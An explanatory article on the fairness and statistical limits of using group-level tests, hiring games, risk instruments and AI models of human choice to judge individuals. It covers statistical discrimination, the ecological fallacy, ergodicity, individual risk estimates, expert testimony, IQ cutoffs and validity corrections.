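# Using group-level psychological and cognitive models to make decisions about individuals: fairness and security

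## What group-level models are and where they are used

A group-level model is a test, statistical model or AI model fitted to data on many people. Its output describes what people with given features tend to do. Examples include aptitude tests, personality questionnaires and the risk scores that judges see at bail hearings. Employers, courts and public agencies use these models to make decisions about individuals or to write rules for everyone. However, a statement can be true of a population on average and false of a particular member. The group-to-individual gap is the difference between what holds for the population and what anyone can say about the member.

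In early 2021, the BBC's *The computers rejecting your job application* described a journalist's own experience with one such model when she applied for a job at a publisher. Before any interview, the publisher had her play a set of simple online games at home, which usually takes 25 minutes. She counted dots in two boxes against the clock, inflated a balloon for money and tried to stop before it burst, and matched emotions to facial expressions. Software from pymetrics, a New York company, then passed or failed her based on how she played. She did not learn the result, and nobody had called her for an interview when she wrote the article.

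*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pymetrics turned applicants' game play into hiring recommendations. For each job, at least 50 people already in that role played the games, and Pymetrics trained a classifier to tell their play apart from that of random people in its database. The classifier then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score under 0.5 became "do not recommend". Between December 2018 and December 2022, that happened to 41.8 percent of applications. The employer could in principle overrule the recommendation, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues count a "do not recommend" as a rejection. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), an audit done with the company's cooperation and with four of its staff as co-authors, adds that the employees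 were supposed to be the strong performers in the role, and that the model used 64 measurements of how a person plays.

The score therefore measures how closely someone's play resembles that of the strong performers. This helps an employer only to the extent that the strong performers' way of playing is related to why they perform well, and fifty colleagues can easily share habits that have nothing to do with their performance.

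### Five kinds of model

Cognitive ability tests set problems in areas such as reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic, and turn the right answers into a score. One example is the US military's Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), whose makers publish how they built the scale. To set the norms for enlistment, interviewers screened some 75,000 households for young people in 1997, and about 6,000 Americans aged 18 to 23 then took the test, according to the programme's website, Official ASVAB. The study deliberately over-sampled Black and Hispanic youth and weighted the results back to national proportions. A recruit today receives a percentile relative to that sample, so a score of 90 means that the recruit did as well as or better than 90 percent of it. The armed forces use the scores to decide who may enlist and in which job, and schools use them for career guidance.

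Such a percentile ranks a person against the young people of 1997. Finding out whether a high rank goes with good work requires records of people who took the test and then did the job. Based on that kind of evidence, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which advises federal agencies on hiring, rates cognitive tests as good predictors of performance in a wide variety of jobs, and better ones for more complex jobs. OPM also warns in *Cognitive Ability Tests* that the tests typically produce larger racial and ethnic score differences than other valid predictors do.

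People taking a personality inventory rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. Their answers are turned into a profile of traits, most often the "Big Five": extroversion, emotional stability, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Developers compare the profiles of many workers with their job ratings to learn which traits matter for which work. Employers often give the inventories to large groups of applicants as a first screen, especially for jobs with a lot of customer contact or teamwork. According to OPM's *Personality Tests*, the inventories tend to predict performance less well than cognitive tests but show few if any average differences between men and women or between racial groups. For this reason, OPM favors using the two together.

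The US Marine Corps is trying out a personality test, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System, which applicants can take in the same sitting as the ASVAB. *Move over, ASVAB?* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Corps has almost seven years of data on the test. Carlos Ruiz, the Corps' most senior enlisted Marine, says he barely passed the ASVAB. His career is not much evidence against the ASVAB, though, because a score can predict well across thousands of recruits and still be wrong about one of them.

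Game-based assessments, like the one the journalist played, infer traits from behaviour instead of asking about them. The data come from the vendor's pool of players and the client's staff, so the part that defines "good" may rest on 50 to 100 people. The output is usually a recommendation in two or three grades. The BBC article lists McDonald's, JP Morgan, PwC and Kraft Heinz among pymetrics' clients. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) surveyed 18 vendors and found that they sold games, question-based tests, video analysis and a virtual-reality assessment. Most of the vendors had 50 or fewer employees. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The ICO's *Key findings* place behaviour games and psychometric tests early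 in the process, before an applicant deals with a person. They are used mainly for jobs that attract very many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where a CV has little on it yet.

Actuarial risk instruments take their name from insurance. A developer collects records of people whose outcome is already known, such as several thousand defendants released before trial. The developer identifies which recorded facts (such as age, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings) were associated with the outcome and assigns points to them. A person's total corresponds to a probability or to a band such as "low" or "high" risk. Judges, parole boards and probation officers use these instruments, and lenders, insurers and child-protection agencies use similar ones. Many of the facts are already on file, so unlike someone taking a test, the person being assessed can do little or nothing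 on the day to improve the score.

The newest kind is the AI model trained to predict human choices in general. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts what a participant will choose in an experiment described in words. Psychologists use such models to test theories. A related practice is to replace a survey with simulated respondents, which are language models that answer as a given person or type of person would.

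### The basic measures

ASVAB subtest scores have an average of 50. According to Official ASVAB, about half the young population scores 50 or more and about 16 percent scores 60 or more. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16 percent of people score more than one standard deviation above the average, so here one standard deviation is 10 points.

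The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If group A averages 50 and group B averages 45, each with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. This is a substantial gap by the usual conventions, yet about 31 percent of group B score above group A's average.

Suppose an employer sets a pass mark of 50 and 200 people from each group apply. About 100 people from group A pass, and about 62 from group B. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a step, so it is about 50 percent for group A and 31 percent for group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, which is about 0.62 for group B. US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason for scrutiny if the gap is also statistically significant.

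A correlation describes how closely two quantities move together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation), with negative values when one falls as the other rises. If 100 employees scored in the upper half on a test, about 50 of them would also be in the upper half for job performance by chance, when the correlation is 0, and all 100 would be when it is 1. The correlation between a score and the outcome it is supposed to predict measures the score's validity. OPM's *Developing Your Assessment Strategy* puts useful assessments in the range of 0.20 to 0.60. If both quantities follow a bell curve, those figures correspond to about 56 and 70 of the 100 employees. A test at the lower end can still be worth having for an employer who hires thousands, since small improvements add up over many decisions, but it is a weak basis for a decision about a single applicant.

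The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs. If 300 of 1,000 released defendants miss a court date, the base rate is 30 percent. Predicting that every defendant will appear would then be right 70 percent of the time, so a claim that an instrument is "70 percent accurate" means little until the base rate is known. The base rate is easily confused with the selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives a particular decision.

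In law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership. Kelly Trindel, who worked for pymetrics, gives the example of a recruiter who discards a résumé because the name suggests that the applicant is black. Disparate impact, or adverse impact, means that a rule applied equally to everyone disadvantages one group much more than another. The pass mark of 50 above does this without any ill will. The US Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a ground for a discrimination claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Leaving race and sex out of a model's inputs removes the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but disparate impact can remain. The pymetrics games do not overtly carry demographic information, yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants for some positions.

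### Stereotyping and statistical discrimination

Trindel's recruiter is also stereotyping. He applies a generalisation about a group to one of its members, probably without ever having checked it against data. He does not read the résumé, so nothing in it can change his mind.

Statistical discrimination means judging a person by the average of a group because information about the person is missing or costly. Economists have worked on the idea since the 1970s, and its logic is easiest to see in numbers. Say that 80 percent of the variation in a test's scores reflects real differences in ability and the other 20 percent is luck on the day. Two applicants both score 60, one from group A (average 50) and one from group B (average 45). The best estimate of each one's ability moves the score a fifth of the way back towards the group's average:

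estimate = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

The estimates are then 58 for the applicant from group A and 57 for the applicant from group B. An employer who cares only about accuracy will prefer the applicant from group A, although the two did equally well on the test. The employer need not dislike anyone or believe anything false. The gap shrinks as the test becomes more accurate. With no test the estimates would be 50 and 45, and with a perfect test both would be 60. Individual evidence affects the statistical discriminator in a way that it does not affect the recruiter with the résumé.

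Decisions based on accurate generalisations about groups can still be unfair to individuals. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a fire service that excludes women because women as a group are less likely to meet the strength requirements. The generalisation may well be accurate, but the objection is that it is needlessly coarse, because the service could give every applicant a fitness test. *Relative notions of fairness* concedes that no assessment can be perfectly individual, since any judgement about a person draws on experience with other people. It also describes an objection that greater accuracy would not answer. If a group's average is low because of past injustice, acting on that average penalises people for a harm they have already suffered.

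By design, a group-level model does something close to statistical discrimination. Its groups may be defined by how people play the balloon game, for example, rather than by sex. The argument is then about how finely the model divides people and how closely its divisions happen to follow sex, race or disability.

### What the models are for, and what can go wrong

Employers and armed forces use these models to select people. The ICO describes a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Such a company needs to rank applicants correctly but has little use for exact probabilities, so overrating everyone by the same amount would not change who is selected. The model's mistakes are hard to detect because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

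Predicting one person's risk is a different task from ranking people for a limited number of places. At a bail hearing, the judge wants to know how likely the defendant is to miss a later court date, so the estimate itself has to be accurate. An instrument can rank defendants perfectly and still report a 40 percent risk for someone whose true risk is 20 percent, and that error may be enough to get the person jailed.

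A policy maker may not need to judge any individual. An agency deciding whether to enrol workers in a pension by default wants to know how many will stay enrolled, and an average is the right kind of fact for that. The gap between group and individual matters much less here than whether the people in the data resemble the people the rule will cover, and whether the rule hurts a minority even though the average result is good. People do move models from one of these uses to another, and evidence that supports one use does not automatically support the next. For example, a ranking that works well for filling places may not give usable probabilities.

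Most of the literature discusses unfairness to groups. This unfairness can come from the data. In the BBC article, Sandra Wachter of Oxford University points out that an algorithm trained on past chief executives and professors will select more men.

Security is the other concern, and it covers both attacks on the system and abuse of the model. Applicants attack a personality inventory when they work out which answers the employer wants, and OPM warns that transparent items make this easy. Whoever holds the model or its data can also abuse it to harm the people it describes. By 2021, pymetrics held game records from more than two million people, and an owner of such data could try to infer things the players never agreed to reveal. Measures to improve either security or fairness can weaken the other. For example, a vendor that keeps its scoring secret makes cheating harder, but also makes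 it harder for outsiders to check whether the scoring is fair.

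## Working out how much a group finding says about one person

Two people apply for a job and take a test with a validity of 0.31. One scores a standard deviation above the average and the other scores exactly at the average. If the employer hires both, the higher scorer will be the better worker about 59 percent of the time. With a validity of 0.51, it would be about 66 percent. Industrial psychologists long used 0.51 as the validity of cognitive ability tests for predicting job performance, but a later re-analysis put it at 0.31.

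### From a correlation to two applicants

The calculation assumes that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and it measures both in standard deviations from the average. If r is the validity, then

performance = r × test score + everything else

"Everything else" covers what the test misses, such as training, health, a good or bad manager, and luck. Its standard deviation is √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 when r is 0.31. The higher scorer's expected performance is therefore 0.31 standard deviations above average and the other applicant's is 0, but either of them can land a long way from that. The difference between their performances averages 0.31 and has a standard deviation of 0.95 × √2, or 1.34. The chance that the higher scorer comes out ahead is

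Φ( r × k / √(2 × (1 − r²)) )

where k is the number of standard deviations between the two test scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. Here that gives Φ(0.31 / 1.34) = Φ(0.23), or 59 percent.

By the same formula, an employer could be 90 percent sure that one applicant will outperform another with an average score only if the first scored about 5.6 standard deviations above the average on the test. Roughly one person in 70 million scores that high. With a validity of 0.51, the first applicant would need to score 3.1 standard deviations above the average, which about one person in a thousand does.

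A forecast for a single applicant is just as imprecise. Before any test, the employer can be 95 percent confident only that any given applicant's performance will fall between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the test with validity 0.31, the range runs from about the 6th percentile to the 98th.

The test can still be useful to the employer. The table compares people who scored one standard deviation above the average with people who scored at the average. It gives the chance that the higher-scoring side performs better, on average, when each side has 1, 25 or 100 people.

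| Validity | 1 against 1 | 25 against 25 | 100 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.31 | 59% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.51 | 66% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 70% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

When results are averaged over 100 people, "everything else" mostly cancels out, while the part the test predicts does not. More data on the test would not change the 59 percent figure for a single pair.

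Comparisons between groups work the same way. Groups A and B from the earlier example have averages of 50 and 45, which gives a d of 0.5. The difference between two people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, so a random member of A outscores a random member of B with probability Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.354), or about 64 percent. A recruiter who always chose the member of group A would choose the lower scorer in more than a third of pairs. It is also hard to infer a person's group from their score. Guessing "A" for every score above 47.5 and "B" for every score below it would be right with probability Φ(d / 2), or about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random.

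### Correlations between places

In the examples so far, the group finding pointed the right way for individuals, but only weakly. It can also point the wrong way. The sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, gives an example from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9 percent of the foreign-born could not read and write, against 3.1 percent of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine large regions it was −0.619.

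Anyone who had only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than native-born people. The usual explanation for the reversal is that immigrants settled in states where native-born people were unusually literate.

State percentages cannot settle such a question because they contain only totals. Imagine a town of 100 people, 10 of them foreign-born and 10 of them illiterate. The ten illiterate people may be the ten immigrants, or all of them may be natives, and the town's percentages are the same either way. Robinson gave the exact relation, which can be written as

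correlation across areas = ( r − w × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) ) / (a × b)

Here r is the correlation across all persons, w is the average correlation among persons within the same area, and a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly each trait clusters by area. Most traits cluster only weakly, so the formula divides by a small number, and a small difference between r and w can change the result greatly. If a and b are both 0.2, for example, weak positive correlations of 0.118 across persons and 0.148 within areas give a strong negative correlation of −0.60 across areas.

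Robinson slightly overstated his case when he wrote that correlations within areas are certainly no larger than the correlation in the whole population. In his own immigrant example, the correlation within areas must be above the whole-population figure of 0.118, or his formula could not give a negative number. His practical conclusion that area correlations are no substitute for individual ones still holds, because it does not depend on that claim.

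The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship found between groups also holds between individuals. For example, if districts with many renters have more benefit fraud, it does not follow that renters commit more of it. The sociologists Robinson criticised used area data because they had nothing better, and an agency that knows a lot about neighbourhoods but little about their residents is in the same position today.

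### Differences between people and changes within a person

Data on individuals can mislead too, if each person appears only once. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives a typing example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they have more experience, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. A manager who told staff to type faster because of the first finding would get more errors.

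Results from comparing people and results from following one person over time are certain to agree only for what mathematicians call an ergodic process. Peter Molenaar brought this argument into psychology in a 2004 paper. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, explains it using a block of data with people along one edge, the things measured along another, and occasions along the third. Most psychological research takes a slice at one occasion and compares the people in it. To learn how one person works, a researcher would have to take a slice for that person across many occasions.

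For data that follow a bell curve, ergodicity requires two conditions. The process must be stable over time, with a constant average, no cycles, and correlations between moments that depend only on how far apart they are. Every person must also follow the same model, with the same parameter values. Where either condition fails, Molenaar argues, no lawful relation connects the results of comparing people with the results of following one person over time. Learning, development and adaptation, such as a recruit's adaptation to basic training, all involve growth or decline, so they fail the stability condition almost by definition.

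This is a mathematical result, and it does not show how far real data depart from the ideal. Fisher and colleagues tried to measure that using six existing data sets from the United States and the Netherlands, in which the same people had reported or been measured many times. In one, 78 people, 43 with an anxiety or depressive disorder and 35 without, rated their mood and behaviour on their phones four times a day for 30 days. In another, 535 Dutch volunteers filled in a diary three times a day for 30 days. Data on heart rate and breathing came from a sleep laboratory.

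For each data set, the researchers calculated the same correlation in two ways so that they could compare the results. First, they correlated two variables, such as depressed mood and worry, across each person's answers over time, which gave one correlation per person. Then they correlated the same variables across all the people on each occasion, which gave one correlation per occasion.

The average between-person and within-person correlations agreed well in four of nine comparisons, but not in the other five. Worry and depressed mood had an average correlation of 0.71 across people and 0.40 within persons, with individuals ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. Some people showed no link between fear and avoidance, although treatment for phobias relies on that link. Over the nine comparisons, the standard deviation of the within-person correlations was 2.09 to 4 times that of the between-person ones,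 and 2.84 times on average. After Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of each moment on the next, the average fell to 2.56 times.

The multiple is easy to misread because it depends partly on the number of people in the study. The spread among persons reflects real differences between them, plus some noise. The spread among occasions is mostly noise, because the correlation across 78 people will vary slightly each time they are asked. With 1,000 people on every occasion, the spread among occasions would shrink and the multiple would grow, even if people differed from one another just as much. The paper also reports that single variables varied on average 7.85 times as much within persons as between them, but this figure is best ignored because it appears to compare single ratings with averages over a whole sample. Depressed mood, on a scale of 100, has a standard deviation of 22 in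 one column and 2.8 in the other, which is close to the 2.5 expected from averaging 78 ratings (22 divided by the square root of 78). The wide range of the individual correlations does hold up, because chance would produce a much narrower range with more than a hundred answers per person.

In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Janne Adolf and Eiko Fried accept the data but dispute the conclusion. They argue that there is a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. If researchers know what makes people differ, they can control for it and draw a conditional inference. Randomisation does part of this by design, so a drug trial supports a claim about the effect on the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. The correction is fair, but the effect on a particular patient may still differ from the average.

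Experiments on how people think have a related weakness. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) point out that many experimental psychologists want to describe processes that most people share, but some of their designs cannot test claims about individuals. They add that researchers often report only the group analysis even when the design would allow them to analyze individuals. An average slowing of 20 milliseconds in a reaction-time task may mean that everyone slows by 20, or that a quarter of the participants slow by 80 and the rest not at all. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using a model fitted to the averages or a simulated respondent that only reproduces them.

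How much ergodicity matters for a hiring test depends on how the employer uses the test. It does not matter for choosing between two applicants, because that choice depends on differences between people, and a correlation across people is direct, though weak, evidence of those differences. It does matter if the employer uses the same correlation to advise employees. Even if conscientious employees perform better, an employee who becomes more conscientious will not necessarily improve, and a training course aimed at the trait will not necessarily pay for itself. Only an experiment or data that follow people over time can support those claims.

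### The dispute over individual risk

The problem of the single case is hardest for risk scores, because the outcome is a yes or a no and the decision may be about somebody's liberty. In 2007 the forensic psychology researchers Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that actuarial risk instruments are too imprecise to use on individuals. One instrument they examined was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. It is based on a sample of 618 people, of whom 192 committed another violent act during a follow-up of up to ten years.

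Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated two margins of error for each category. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, give the figures for the fifth category, in which 35 percent had reoffended. The 95 percent interval was 27 to 44 percent for the group and 3 to 91 percent for an individual in it. Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that the individual-level results were "virtually meaningless".

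Both intervals come from the same formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 for estimating a proportion p from a sample of n people:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

The group interval of 27 to 44 percent uses n = 116, the number of people in the fifth category. To get the individual interval, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1.

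With n = 1 the interval is always between 79 and 89 percentage points wide, whatever p is. Even if nobody in a category had ever reoffended, it would run from 0 to 79 percent. The width therefore carries no information about the VRAG or about violence, and even a perfect instrument would get an interval 79 points wide. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula is meaningless with 1 in place of n, because the 35 percent came from a sample of many people.

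Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond. Over 10,000 deals the player can expect to win 74 to 76 percent of the time, but for one deal their method gives an interval of 12 to 99 percent. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, answers that this is the interval for a player who has never heard of a deck of cards, draws one card, and somehow learns that it was a quarter diamond. The method discards everything the group data established. A player who knows the deck cannot be confident of winning the next deal, but knows the chance is exactly 75 percent and that a ticket paying a dollar for a win is worth 75 cents.

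Mossman makes the same point with a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next coin from a given jar comes from the Denver mint. Each jar stands for a VRAG category, and the sisters' records of past draws match the data for that category. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister's best estimate is that 17 percent of its coins are from Denver. She cannot say what the next coin will be, but she knows that 17 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is from Denver, and she would be foolish to bet as if she knew nothing. A court deciding whether to release someone also has to act despite uncertainty, so its task is closer to setting that price than to predicting exactly what will happen.

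Mossman and Sellke also explain how the ordinary group interval can inform decisions. Suppose the law allowed confinement above some threshold of risk. If the threshold lies outside a category's interval, knowing the true rate would very probably not change the decision. If it lies inside, the decision may well be wrong, but following the best estimate is still the sensible policy.

Hart and Cooke later used a different method, fitting a statistical model to four items from a sexual violence instrument for 90 sex offenders. The intervals for individuals were again very wide. These intervals are meaningful, but they are wide mostly because 90 cases are too few to estimate the model precisely. Mossman gets narrower intervals with the same type of model on 618 draws, and intervals of this kind narrow as cases are added. So the statistical argument against individual risk estimates as such fails,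 and Imrey and Dawid were justified in calling it "seriously mistaken" in many particulars.

Some of the worry behind it is still justified, though. Imrey and Dawid define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, which can differ widely. In a category with a rate of 35 percent, everyone may have a risk of 35 percent, or half may have a risk of 5 percent and half a risk of 65 percent. About 35 in 100 will reoffend in either case, so the follow-up data that support the 35 percent figure cannot show which is true. Mossman and Sellke reply that unspecified differences should not affect a rational decision. That is right for a judge who has no further information, but less so for one who could get more and relies on the score alone.

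Dawid (2014) concludes in *On Individual Risk* that the idea of individual risk remains highly problematic philosophically but that people can still make practical use of it. Requiring individual risks to match what happens in groups essentially fixes their values, but only relative to a stated body of information. In one of his examples, released offenders had done an impulse-control task in a brain scanner. Those with low activity in one brain region had a 52 percent chance of rearrest within four years, and those with high activity had a 31 percent chance. Before the scan, an offender's risk lies somewhere between those figures, and after it, his risk is one or the other. Both the earlier and later numbers are correct for what the assessor knew at the time. When an expert says that someone "has" a risk of 52 percent, it is always fair to ask what information went into the number and what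 it would be with the next obvious fact added.

The most practical problem is whether the person belongs to the population that supplied the figures. Mossman, who defends the use of these instruments, cites research showing that the reoffending rate for a given score varies from place to place. A score can rank people equally well in two populations and still correspond to different probabilities, because the base rates differ. The sisters' estimates work because the next penny comes from the same jar, but a defendant in one country may not belong to the same population as patients released from a hospital in another, many years earlier. This objection applies to any instrument that reports a probability, including COMPAS, the best-known one in American courts. Researchers can answer it with local follow-up data, but not with a formula for margins of error.

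Mossman also reminds critics that actuarial methods typically do better than unaided clinical judgement, so a court that rejects the score for its uncertainty will usually get a guess that is more uncertain and has no number attached.

### What an expert may tell a court

When scientists testify, courts have to apply research about groups to a single case. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, propose that judges separate two kinds of evidence. Framework evidence describes a general scientific finding, such as that benzene can cause leukaemia. Diagnostic evidence concerns whether the case at hand is an instance of that finding, such as whether benzene caused this plaintiff's leukaemia.

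Faigman and colleagues illustrate the difference between framework and diagnostic evidence with a woman of 38 who has breast cancer and sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. The doctor's expert gives framework evidence, testifying that according to research, the best age for the test is between forty and fifty. The patient's expert knows the research but has seen hundreds of patients, some with similar histories, and gives diagnostic evidence that this woman should have had a mammogram at 35. That opinion needs its own support, beyond the general research on mammograms. Faigman and colleagues hold that diagnostic testimony is admissible only if the framework behind it is, but that a framework may be admissible even if nobody can validly apply it to the individual.

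Research on eyewitnesses is a clear example of group findings that can inform a court without supporting a conclusion about an individual. Psychologists have good evidence that witnesses identify strangers less reliably when a weapon is present or when the stranger is of another race. Almost all of them agree that this research cannot show whether a particular witness is mistaken, or how likely that is. Many American courts accept this limit. In *United States v. Smith* (2009), the judge let the expert explain the research to the jury but not discuss the witnesses. In *State v. McLean* (2007), by contrast, a North Carolina appeals court approved the exclusion of an expert partly because he had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene, and so had no opinion on the identification itself. Such a rule excludes experts who respect the limits of the evidence and gives those willing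 to overstate it a better chance of testifying.

The rules of evidence do not settle how specific an expert may be when applying a group finding to one person. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) requires federal judges to check that the method behind expert testimony is valid, and *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) lets them exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, but neither case addresses this question. Faigman and colleagues found courts inconsistent on it and rarely willing to explain their choice.

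Their distinction is useful for risk scores because it separates claims that need different support. "Thirty-five percent of the offenders in this category committed another violent act" is a framework statement, and the follow-up study supports it. "This man's record puts him in the category" is a fact that a second rater can check. "This man's risk is 35 percent" is diagnostic, and it also needs evidence that he resembles the men in the study. An opposing lawyer should ask for that evidence, and an expert who lacks it can still testify to the first two statements.

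### A single score and a fixed line

Some decisions turn on where one person's score falls relative to a cut-off. Then even a test that measures exactly the right thing can put someone on the wrong side, because no test gives the same person the same score every time. The standard error of measurement says how much a person's scores would scatter over repeated testing:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

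Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a reliability of 0.97 gives a standard error of about 2.6 points. About 95 percent of a person's scores would then fall within five points of their true average. An interval around one person's IQ makes sense, unlike Hart, Michie and Cooke's intervals, because a person can take the test again and their scores will scatter around that average.

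The US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) but left the states to decide who qualifies. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before a prisoner could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. The majority noted that a score of 71 represents a range of 66 to 76 with 95 percent confidence, and that Florida had treated it as exact. The Court held that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be able to present other evidence, including how well he manages everyday life.

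Measurement error is not a reason to abandon cutoffs. If Florida had moved its limit to 75, a prisoner who scored 76 could have made the same complaint as Hall. With a fixed number, officials also have to treat everyone alike and cannot make exceptions for people they like. The remedy in *Hall* keeps the cutoff where it is but changes how scores near it are treated, because those scores alone cannot show whether a prisoner is intellectually disabled.

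Outside capital cases, some states still use a strict IQ cutoff. In August 2026 four young people sued Connecticut over its rule for who can get disability services. According to the Center for Children's Advocacy (2026), which represents them, all four have a diagnosis of intellectual disability, and the state's Department of Developmental Services turned them down because each had at least one IQ score above the limit. One of them, Andrew Baylis, needs constant supervision. The Center says that Connecticut is one of three states that rely only on a strict IQ cutoff, and that most others treat IQ as one factor among several. The suit asks the state's Superior Court to find that the rule violates due process and equal protection. These facts are the plaintiffs' account, which a court would have to test.

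The arithmetic supports them in one respect. If the limit is 70 and the standard error is 2.5 points, a person whose true average is 68, and who ought to qualify, has about a 21 percent chance of scoring above 70 on any one test. If a single high score is enough for a refusal, and the errors on different tests are independent, that person has a 61 percent chance of losing the services after four tests. A child whom a school or clinic has tested more often is therefore more likely to be wrongly refused. If the department averaged the four scores instead, the chance of a wrongful refusal would be about 5 percent.

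## Checking that a score measures and predicts the right thing

Both validity figures for cognitive ability tests, 0.51 and 0.31, come largely from studies more than fifty years old. Psychologists disagree mainly about how to correct the raw results. An employer comparing vendors' validity figures needs to know how they were calculated, because the calculation involves several choices.

### From the job to a correlation

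A validation study normally starts with a job analysis, in which someone watches and interviews people who do the job, then lists what they do and what doing it well requires. For a supermarket cashier, the list might include scanning quickly, giving the right change and staying polite with an angry customer. A test that stays close to that list is usually a better choice. In a 2023 review of the evidence on hiring methods, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that methods built around a particular job predict performance better on average than measures of general traits such as ability or personality. These job-specific methods include work samples, job knowledge tests and structured interviews (where every applicant gets the same planned questions).

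The researcher then chooses an outcome to represent "good performance", usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors who rate the same people agree only moderately, with a reliability of about 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managers. Sackett and colleagues add that published studies often don't report what the raters were judging. Counting output can be more reliable, but only with enough data. For the number of items cashiers processed per minute, one week's figure had a reliability of 0.80 and four weeks' figures together had 0.95.

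The choice of outcome also affects which tests seem to predict well. In the 1980s the US Army had soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. Most people try hard for a few minutes when observed, so this measures the best a soldier can do. Average performance over months also depends on effort, and Sackett and colleagues expect ability tests to predict it less well.

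The next step is to correlate the scores with the outcome. In a predictive study, the researcher tests applicants and later measures the outcome for those the employer hires. In a concurrent study, the researcher tests existing employees and compares their scores with their current ratings. Concurrent studies are quicker and make up about 80 percent of the studies in the big reviews, but existing employees have less reason than applicants to try hard or to fake their answers.

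Finally, the researcher corrects the correlation for factors that lower it, including unreliable measurement of the outcome. The employer cares about performance itself, not one supervisor's opinion of it, so the researcher divides the correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.31. A lower reliability gives a larger correction, so a researcher who picks the lowest reliability estimate risks overstating how well the test predicts performance.

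### Range restriction and the fall from 0.51 to 0.31

The other correction, for range restriction, caused the problems. Range restriction means that the people in a study vary less on the test than the applicants did. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 applicants, hires the 500 with the highest scores, and a year later compares scores with ratings among those 500. The firm has no ratings for the low scorers, so the correlation comes out lower than it would have been among all 1,000.

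In this example the standard deviation of the scores among the hired is only 0.60 of what it was among the applicants. The ratio of the two, U, is 1 / 0.60, or 1.67, and the correction is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.40.

Now suppose that the firm hired the best half on an interview and gave the test to its staff afterwards. Their test scores vary less than the applicants' would have only to the extent that the interview picked up the same thing as the test:

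standard deviation among staff = √(1 − c² × (1 − s²))

Here c is the correlation between the interview and the test, and s is the standard deviation of interview ratings among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If c is 0.5 and s is 0.60, the result is 0.92, so U is only 1.09 and the observed 0.25 becomes 0.27. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues searched for correlations between different kinds of hiring method and found none much above 0.50. The correlation between structured interviews and ability tests was 0.30, which would make U about 1.03 if s is still 0.60.

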